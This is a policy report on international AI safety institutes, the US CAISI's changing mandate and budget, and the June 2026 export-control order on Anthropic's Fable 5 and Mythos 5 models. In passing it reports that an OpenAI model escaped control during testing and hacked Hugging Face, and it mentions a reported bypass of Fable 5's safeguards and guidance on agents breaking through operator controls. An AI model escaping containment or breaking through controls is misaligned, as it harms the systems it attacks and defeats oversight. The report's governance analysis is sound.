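Pre-release testing depends even more on the developer. The American and British institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet during what NIST calls a "limited period of pre-deployment access" and gave Anthropic their findings before the model's public release. They did the same for OpenAI's o1 that December, running what NIST calls "separate but complementary tests". No exercise by the whole Network has examined a model this early.

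Singapore's institute has helped lead all three of the Network's exercises, but its government still depends on developers' willingness to cooperate. In October 2026, Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry and promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). Other Network members would presumably need their own agreements.

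If institutes can share only tests on open-weight models, they can no longer warn a developer while it can still repair or delay a model. They also cannot examine safeguards that exist only on the company's servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Nor can they study together what the strongest closed models can do, which was the main reason for founding the institutes. A weaker model may fail at a hacking task that a stronger one can do easily, so institutes can infer little about the danger from the weaker model's failure.

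The Network chose to test open models in 2024, when the American institute was its chair and was testing closed models with Britain, so export controls did not cause that choice. The exercises were always about testing methods, and the February 2025 report warned readers not to treat its results as a sign that any model was unsafe or ready for release. American restrictions therefore threaten the tests that two or three governments arrange with a developer much more than they threaten the Network's own exercises.

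Those exercises seem to have stopped. Adan and colleagues (November 2026) found no published exercise by the Network after July 2025. Export controls are a poor explanation, because tests on open-weight models need no licence and the gap began almost a year before the June order. Members may have turned to written guidance instead. Pairs of institutes have continued to work together, though. Besides the Singaporean and Korean test, Japan and Korea held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, with 30 participants, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*.

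### What shared software and methods can replace

Britain's institute created Inspect, an open-source program for testing language models. It records each run, including the messages and tool calls, in a common format, so a colleague in another country can open the record and see where the model went wrong.

In the pilot, the institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot, and had to compare their code afterwards to explain why their scores differed. For the February 2025 cybersecurity test, they agreed on the prompts in advance and used Inspect throughout. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reported that this made the review faster and allowed a more thorough analysis. Korea later built its version of the 2026 data-leak test on Inspect too. Its scores still differed from Singapore's, so common software does not prevent differences, though it helps partners find their cause.

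Published software also remains available when a partner leaves. In the July 2025 exercise, which the United States missed, the cybersecurity testers could use hacking tasks and agents that CAISI had prepared and published, without needing American permission. If CAISI stopped this work, the other members would have to update it themselves, since tasks that challenge today's models will soon be too easy.

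Shared methods can make up for lost access in another way. Suppose Britain can test a new closed model and Canada cannot. If both have run the same test on an open model and got the same score, Canada has good reason to trust Britain's result for the closed one without repeating the test. But at least one institute must still have access and be free to share what it finds. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the Network, keep others to themselves, and decide the rest case by case.

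### What evaluators should disclose

Canada's institute made the fullest argument on this question in its July 2026 paper for the Network. ISED, the Canadian ministry that published the paper, recommends that evaluators be as open as possible by default. They should disclose their aims and methods, the model version and settings they tested, and any ties to the developer.

The Canadians also want evaluators to report uncertainty. If a model answers 83 out of 100 questions correctly, its score on similar questions is likely to be between 74 and 89 per cent. Another model that gets 87 right may therefore be no better, but many public rankings of models don't account for this.

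Evaluators would withhold three kinds of material. The first is test questions that contain details of weapons or cyberattacks. Evaluators could instead describe how they wrote and checked these questions, perhaps with a few invented examples. The second is successful jailbreaks, which they should keep from the public because a full account would show attackers how to repeat them. The third is ordinary test questions, because developers may train new models on anything published, which would make the test worthless. Withholding only a few questions will not be enough, because a developer can generate similar ones from those released.

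How much evaluators disclose should depend on the audience. The public would get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as the Network's members could receive more, and developers might need a full account of a weakness to fix it.

This advice is sensible but awkward to follow under export law, because the exception for published material covers only what is public. If the details of a jailbreak counted as controlled technology, an American laboratory could not rely on that exception to send them confidentially to Ottawa. The institutes can therefore exchange methods and harmless results freely, but legal caution is likely to delay the sharing of findings that matter most for safety.

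## The United States centre and government control over American AI companies

During 2026 the US government began to influence when some American frontier models came out and who could use them first. Its safety institute gained work as a result, but it is still small, and officials elsewhere in Washington make most of the decisions.

### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. When the department announced the institute's leadership, Secretary Gina Raimondo called "working in lockstep with our allies" fundamental to the task. The institute could not compel anyone to hand over a model, so it signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024.

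In early 2025 the US AI Safety Institute came close to losing much of its staff. The new Trump administration was firing probationary employees, recent hires with little job protection, who made up most of the institute's workforce. *How AI safety is dying in government* (Axios, 2025) reported that the institute was a target. As of March it had escaped the cuts, which *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (Axios, 2025) attributed to resistance in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's technical expertise. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had signed an agreement to work with the institute, which his cost-cutting team was threatening. On this account the institute owed its survival to American supporters, and its foreign partners played no part.

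In May 2025, a source told Axios that an early draft of the announcement about the institute's future kept largely the same responsibilities, including international engagement. The final version, which MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* dates to 3 June 2025, differed from that draft. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and renamed the institute CAISI.

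Much of the old work remained. CAISI would still write guidelines for testing, help industry develop voluntary standards and sign voluntary agreements with developers. It would still test models for dangerous capabilities, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

CAISI's foreign duties changed more. The department told it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". CAISI would also assess adversaries' AI systems, look for backdoors in them and track the adoption of foreign AI. The department's statement mentions neither allies nor joint testing.

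The fiscal 2027 budget request added a commercial aim. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) lists "global adoption of American AI" among the purposes of a larger CAISI. This fits a July 2025 policy, which the White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* describes as exporting the country's full technology stack, "from chips to models to standards", to allies and partners.

These duties fit awkwardly with CAISI's membership of the Network. CAISI has instructions to resist some of what another member, the European Union's AI Office, may do under its statutory powers. The export policy could still benefit the partners. A government that buys American models for its hospitals will want to know how they fail, and CAISI could share its results. But CAISI also has a duty to promote those models, so it is not an ideal source of information about their faults.

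CAISI changed its name again in the autumn of 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes the order. The tasks listed on the centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

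### Testing and licensing in one department

The centre shares a department and a secretary with BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, and Lutnick said in a 2025 statement that he expected the two to work together regularly. Such cooperation is sensible. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, argues that policymakers need an expert team to tell them how far American laboratories are ahead of Chinese ones and what that means for export controls. CAISI already does some of this work. According to NIST, it evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and it has since assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

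The arrangement carries a risk for anyone who volunteers information. A developer that lets the centre examine an unreleased model is showing it to a department that can restrict foreigners' access to it, as the department did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A foreign institute that reports a weakness to the centre might likewise contribute to losing its own access. This risk is so far only inferred from the centre's place within the department, but it could make both companies and partners less candid.

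The *American Leadership in AI Act* (Lieu, 2026), a bill from April 2026, would reduce government control over American AI companies by barring federal, state and local agencies from using what a company shares with the centre to regulate that company. An export restriction would probably count as regulation, although a court might have to decide.

### A small budget and no statute

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports the same amount for each of the previous two years. The 2026 sum was less than a fifth of the $55 million that NIST received for AI, according to figures in a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. IFP puts the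 centre's actual budget at about $15 million a year, counting a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal technology fund.

Proposals for future funding vary widely. The largest in Congress is a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million a year, according to a Tech Jacks Solutions briefing for corporate compliance teams.

| Amount per year | What it is | Status |
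|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | Enacted |
| $28.0 million | Administration's request for fiscal 2027, up from a base of $11.0 million | Requested |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | Think-tank estimate |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for a centre that can do all its tasks | Think-tank estimate |
| $20 million | House bill H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Approved in committee |
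| $100 million | Great American AI Act, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | Discussion draft |

The last two amounts are authorisations, which permit Congress to spend up to a certain sum. The centre gets the money only if Congress also appropriates it in a spending law.

At the lower of IFP's two estimates, $26 million, the centre could run basic evaluations of American and foreign models and send a small team to international standards bodies, but it would have limited ability to work with foreign partners. The administration's request is close to that figure. If Congress granted it in full, the centre could test more models but could still have few people to spare for the Network.

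The request would also pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The paper puts CAISI's total at $27 million, apparently because it leaves out a small adjustment to the base. About $5 million of the increase was for research and "publishing of evaluations of frontier models". The administration asked for that money in April 2026, about two months before officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews.

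Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has led the attempt to write CAISI into law. In early June he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would establish CAISI in law and let the Commerce Secretary appoint its director, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The clause that overrides state AI laws has aroused strong opposition, which could stop the rest of the draft from passing.

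A narrower bill, the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363; Obernolte, Foushee and colleagues, 2026), followed on 18 June. It proposed a statutory centre to ensure continued American leadership in AI research and evaluation. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously within about a week, though members thought $20 million in funding was too little. According to the committee's record, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the sum to $100 million and then withdrew it. *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* suggested that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

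Since then Congress has held hearings and asked questions. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". That same week, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had escaped control during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. House members responded with further bills, including one that would require developers to submit their strongest models to private auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill, was still waiting for a committee vote in late August.

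None of these bills appears to have become law. Dille (2026) reports in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that by November the technology coalition Chamber of Progress was looking to the next Congress, in which Democrats will hold the majority, to set safety standards. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. For now the centre depends on annual appropriations and the Commerce Secretary's support.

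Recent turnover in the centre's leadership shows how little protection this offers. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's head has filled in since. A statute that lets the Commerce Secretary choose the director would make the centre harder to close, but it would not prevent further turnover.

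Lieu's bill would do the most for foreign partners because it lists support for "international collaboration" with allies among the centre's activities. However, it would authorise only $10 million, and the centre's legal basis would expire after six years.

### How Washington took a hand in releases

The administration's attitude to testing changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks by themselves. IFP describes the government as largely unprepared. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned bank heads. The agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

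In May CAISI announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). For a short time CAISI seemed the obvious agency to do all such testing.

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that gave officials 60 days to write a framework for reviewing frontier models. Forlini (2026) explains in *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the framework was to define which models qualify and let developers submit them up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. It assigned several agencies to set up the tests. Disputes about how strict the programme should be had delayed the order for weeks.

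The disputes continued after the signing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, drawing on the Wall Street Journal, describes a fight inside the White House over who would review the strongest models. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government put the order into effect.

Later in June, the National Cyber Director's office and Kratsios's office asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the first time the government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Axios' source, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The source did not single out CAISI.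 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already gave selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities so that defenders could repair their systems first. In July The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, citing CNBC, reported that the government would have to approve the partners in both programmes through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearing house for cyber vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that participation was voluntary and that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases". If CNBC's sources are right, a foreign institute that wanted early access through either programme would need the US government's consent as well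 as the company's.

On the day of that report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3, which matched or beat the restricted American models on at least one independent benchmark. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warned that other countries "won't play by our rules". The release is a good argument against the policy, because approved lists can delay access to a dangerous ability only while nobody outside the lists has a similar model.

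OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and other companies went to Washington on 4 August to review the framework that the June order had called for. Forlini reports that the White House did not plan to publish it and would share the details only with companies that chose to take part. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

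Some secrecy about the test questions is reasonable, but there seems to be less reason to keep secret the definition of a qualifying model or the names of the testing agencies. Institutes abroad need to read the framework to align their methods with it.

On 29 September the White House presented an agreement with leading developers alongside the order on the term "Super Intelligence". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News found that the administration had not said how it would monitor the results. By that account, the companies mostly check themselves, which is close to the situation that led governments to found safety institutes in 2023.

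On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. According to Open Magazine, it coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with industry and the public, so testing does not seem to be part of its work.

By then several offices influenced releases, and the centre was among the weakest. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had already in June named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the influential officials, although he does not directly oversee AI testing.

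The accounts of the June order, the GPT-5.6 request and the partner lists mention no role for foreign institutes. Because the June order is voluntary, developers remain free to make their own arrangements with testers abroad. The September request to keep new models from British testers pressed developers to limit these arrangements.

### Has security policy strengthened the centre?

Supporters of the security policy can fairly say that it gave the centre more to do. CAISI had testing agreements with two developers in 2024 and with five by May 2026. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request cut funding for most of NIST's programmes, including quantum science and biotechnology, but proposed more than doubling CAISI's size. Both parties on the House Science Committee want to give it more money, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to do so.

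ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees and leave nothing for computing. Kratsios told Congress that the government struggles to recruit testers because they can easily earn more in private companies.

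The timing also weakens the claim that the centre gained support because of controls. IFP points out that the administration prepared its fiscal 2027 request before the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and so well before the June restrictions. The later calls for $100 million were probably prompted in part by alarm over those models and the attack on Hugging Face. But Congress could have responded to that alarm by improving testing without limiting who may use a model.

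### Has the centre turned inward?

The pause in publication is the best evidence that it has. Foreign testers could use the centre's public reports on American models, but during the pause they get its findings only if it shares them privately. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The pause may not cover Chinese models, since the centre's website carries its assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in mid-June. If so, the centre is informing foreign readers about the dangers of Chinese models but not about those of the American models their citizens use.

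The centre has also moved closer to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others expect the connection to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, but a better-funded centre would be of limited use to the Network if partners did not trust its findings.

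The centre still publishes guidance, lately with domestic security agencies. In October it issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) with the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency. The document sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might take significant actions without instruction and break through the operator's controls. The practices include monitoring the agents, shutting them down, notifying the government and sharing information with the public. This is safety work in the original sense, and it addresses a danger that the 2025 task list did not mention. None of the Network's other members co-authored the document, although they plan to work on agents next.

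However, NIST's news list includes a joint exercise by CAISI and UK AISI, apparently from mid-2026, so the most important partnership was still producing work after the change of mandate. The October guidance is public, and foreign institutes can use it without permission.

Security policy explains only part of the change. Lutnick rewrote the centre's international duties in June 2025, a year before the government restricted any model, and a budget of $10 million would have left little for foreign partners under any mandate. The decisions of 2026 then made the results of American testing harder for outsiders to see and put offices with no tie to the Network in charge of choices about access.

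The centre's next publication may show whether other countries will continue to use at least its methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which the centre released as a draft in November, covers how to measure "uplift", meaning how much a model improves people's ability to do a task such as making a weapon. The Network's members could build on this draft as they did on NIST's earlier one. Anyone, including them, can comment on it until 22 February 2027.

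## The June 2026 export-control order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign person use its two newest models. It withdrew the order eighteen days later. Rozenshtein notes that the United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. The order applied equally to allied governments' testers and hostile governments' spies.

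### The shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work.

The US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had already spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the release, Dawn reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

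Within three days, officials learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards. An administration official said the government tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required an individual licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach.

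Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, compared the result to a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that several less capable models already on the market could produce everything in the Amazon report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

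Officials also gave different reasons for the order. Lutnick wrote that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The official who spoke to Axios said that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own defences. If weak American defences were the problem, American criminals were a threat too, but the order did not restrict them. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, suggests that the order singled out foreigners mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. That seems plausible, since a government that only wanted an unsafe product off the market would have had no reason to distinguish between nationalities.

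### The exemption and the withdrawal

Company engineers and officials met almost daily after the shutdown. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained under the original order. The model with fewer safeguards therefore returned first, presumably because officials could vet a short list of users but not the general public.

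Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* that Lutnick called the organisations on the list "trusted partners". Chatham House points out that all of them were American.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

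Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with a new safeguard, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to the approved American organisations. Although no licence was needed by then, the company said it was still working with the government to extend access to other partners, including international ones.

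Anthropic also offered "designated government partners" earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for tests. Every agency it named in describing this work was American. CAISI, which had little part in that summer's release decisions, therefore stood to gain from the settlement. Anthropic made no similar promise to the institutes abroad.

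### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out in detail.

One legal basis for the order is a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), dated 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had first carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the Act requires. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered them at a hearing in July, saying that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed"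 letters did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). That may be true of such letters in general, but it does not settle whether the interim-controls clause imposes a duty of its own.

The other provision, the military-intelligence rule, lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this fear some factual basis. But applying the rule to every foreigner in the world was unprecedented. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has usually sent "is informed" letters about particular customers, often in China. It is hard to see how a risk of diversion to Chinese military intelligence justifies a ban that also covers, for example, a hospital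 in Toronto.

Even if these provisions applied, the department had to show that it was controlling an item covered by the export rules. A model counts as technology only if people need it to make or use some other item, as they need drawings to build a missile engine. Lutnick did not identify any item that people would need Fable 5 to make or use.

The order also depended on treating an answer to a prompt as an export. Harvard Law Review doubts that an answer "releases" a model's technology, drawing a comparison with ordinary software. Programmers write source code that people can read, and a computer translates it into object code that it can run. The deemed-export rules cover source code but exclude object code, although a skilled engineer can slowly reconstruct the source code from it. Training a rival model on Fable 5's answers is also slow and indirect. By this reasoning, if the chance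 of reconstructing a program does not make object code a controlled release, the chance of imitating a model should not make its answers one.

BIS's own advice supports the same conclusion. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website in June 2026. The House had also passed its bill on remote access that January, which suggests that many lawmakers thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

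Lutnick put the licence requirement on the models themselves, as Harvard Law Review notes, and did not mention particular outputs. This weakens a narrower defence of the order, based on Mayer Brown's suggestion that the department may have wanted to control only what the models could write for an attacker, without claiming authority over AI models in general.

Sanctions law would have been an awkward substitute. It avoids the problem of what counts as an export, since the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But Congress has barred the Treasury from using it to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

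The order was legally weakest in its worldwide reach and its treatment of remote use. Neither weakness made a practical difference, because Anthropic complied within hours, though it said publicly that it disagreed. Few companies would risk prosecution to test either point. In July Kessler told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

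### Controls on model weights

The department would have had a stronger case with the weights, because giving them to a foreigner is probably a release of technology even on the Harvard Law Review's cautious reading. The Biden administration's January 2025 rule covered certain weights but did not address whether a model itself, or access to one, also counted as technology.

Some lawyers writing in June 2026 described that rule as rescinded, and others as merely unenforced. The department had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", but it did not formally remove the text until November 2026. A control on weights was therefore still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, but he did not rely on it. It would not have applied to Fable 5's users, who never received the weights.

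Foreign safety institutes would be better off under a control limited to weights than they were under the June order. They could keep testing a model over the internet or at the developer's offices. They would need a licence only to hold a copy on their own secure computers, for example to study the model's internal workings or to run tests the developer could not see. Although the 2025 rule has formally ended, BIS could still require a licence for a model's weights by sending the developer an "is informed" letter.

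### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. Legion told the court that the shutdown had done "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion asked a judge to strike down the order and indicated that it would also seek an injunction.

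MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion argued the order went beyond both the 2018 Act and the emergency-powers law that authorises sanctions. Legion also argued that a model's answers are informational materials. A ruling on remote access would have been valuable to the safety institutes, which shared Legion's interest in the question but were unlikely to sue a partner government.

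The case was still pending when the government withdrew the order on 30 June, and its outcome is unclear. American courts usually dismiss challenges to withdrawn orders. Legion could have replied that Lutnick had kept the right to restore the order, since judges are wary of letting a defendant end a case by stopping conduct it could easily resume. Unless a court took up that argument, the legal questions about the order remain open.

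### Non-American institutes and foreign researchers

The British institute had finished its pre-release tests before the order came. A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both models, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister also said that the models were now unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether the institute had kept separate access. The order applied to foreign government bodies as it did to any other foreign person, and Chatham House lists institutes outside the United States among those whose access it restricted. There is no public confirmation that Anthropic cut off the British testers' accounts, though it would have needed a licence to keep them open.

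Anthropic was rebuilding Fable 5's safeguards during those weeks. It reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It mentions no British test of the new ones, although UK AISI had helped to test the originals. If the order shut out the British team, it removed an independent check when a second opinion would have been most useful.

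British access recovered, and AISI's *Incident Report* shows that the institute was testing Mythos 5 again by 28 July. In the terms used for the other cases, the order did not affect the institute's existence or most of its activity, but interrupted its function on two models for several weeks at most.

It is unclear how private testing organisations in the United States treated their foreign researchers. Under the order, a French citizen at a laboratory in California needed a licence unless she was a permanent resident. From 26 June, her employer could have given her Mythos 5 without one, but only if the laboratory was listed in the annex. Anthropic, quoted by Mayer Brown, described the listed bodies as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure", which does not seem to cover research laboratories. Anthropic had switched the models off for her American colleagues too.

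The order affected the institutes' governments in different ways. The European Union lost the Mythos access it had just negotiated. *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reported that British officials had lobbied the White House for a national exemption but had achieved little by 15 June. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called for "sovereign AI capability". Singapore's government was calmer. Its digital ministry told parliament that frontier models mattered for advanced research and cybersecurity but accounted for a small share of demand, and that it would keep access to several providers (MDDI, 2026).

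Using several providers is sensible for a hospital or a bank, which can switch to another model, but a safety institute that has lost access to Fable 5 cannot learn about it by testing a competing model.

### A British team under the order

An imaginary British institute has a four-person cyber team in London, made up of three employees (a British engineer, an Indian researcher and an American citizen) and a French academic on a short contract. The team wants to test both models over the internet. The example assumes, as the department did, that this counts as an export.

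Under the letter of 12 June, the institute was itself a foreign person, so Anthropic needed a licence to give it any access. The American's citizenship did not exempt her, because the order also covered exports "to any destination worldwide" and she worked in London. She could have used the models on a trip to California, but not in order to pass what she learned about the technology back to her employer. If the institute had obtained a licence for itself, letting the Indian researcher work with the technology could still have counted as a deemed re-export to India, so the application would have had to cover him as well. The State, Defense and Energy Departments also review licence applications, so a quick answer was unlikely.

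The team might then have asked an American partner to run its test scripts, but that was also risky. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that the order could cover indirect use, such as an automated system that forwards foreign employees' requests to the models. It would have been safer for the partner to run its own tests and publish the results.

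The 26 June exemption did not affect this team because the institute was not on the list. The last column of the table shows what would have happened if Lutnick had added the institute.

| Member of the team | Letter of 12 June | Exemption of 26 June, as issued | Exemption with the institute on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| British engineer | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence for Mythos 5 |
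| Indian researcher | Licence needed | Licence needed | No licence for Mythos 5 |
| American citizen | Licence needed in London | Licence needed in London | No licence for Mythos 5 |
| French academic on contract | Licence needed | Licence needed | Probably still needed, as not an employee |

Mixed nationality was easy to deal with, although it looks like the hardest part of the problem. Lutnick exempted the foreign employees of every listed organisation, whatever their country of origin. A British engineer at a listed American company could apparently have used Mythos 5, while a counterpart at the British government's institute could not.

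A listed institute would still have needed a licence for Fable 5. It could have tested what the underlying model could do, but not the public version's safeguards, which were the subject of the dispute.

### How a standing exemption could work

Britain asked for an exemption for the whole country. A request to exempt a few public testing bodies would be much smaller, and the department could grant it before the next emergency.

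American export law already has models for such an exemption. The Export Administration Regulations contain an exception, known as GOV, for certain exports to agencies of cooperating governments. Another, Strategic Trade Authorization, lets companies send some controlled items to close allies without a licence if the recipient first signs a statement accepting conditions. An institute could not simply rely on these exceptions in a case like Anthropic's, because controls based on dangerous end uses, such as the military-intelligence rule, generally override them. The new exemption would have to state that it also applied to such controls, including any imposed by letter.

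A rule could combine these models with the wording of 26 June. It might let a developer give a listed government testing body, or anyone working under its direction, remote access to a model for safety testing without a licence. "Anyone working under its direction" would cover the French academic and staff on secondment. If Washington worried about particular nationalities, it could exclude citizens of a few named countries, though an institute might then have to move some of its own researchers off a project.

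The rule should cover every version of a model, with and without safeguards, but exclude the weights, which most tests do not require. It should let listed institutes exchange their findings, because they might otherwise need a licence to warn one another. In return, the institutes could accept security inspections, log their tests and promise to report any flaw to the developer first.

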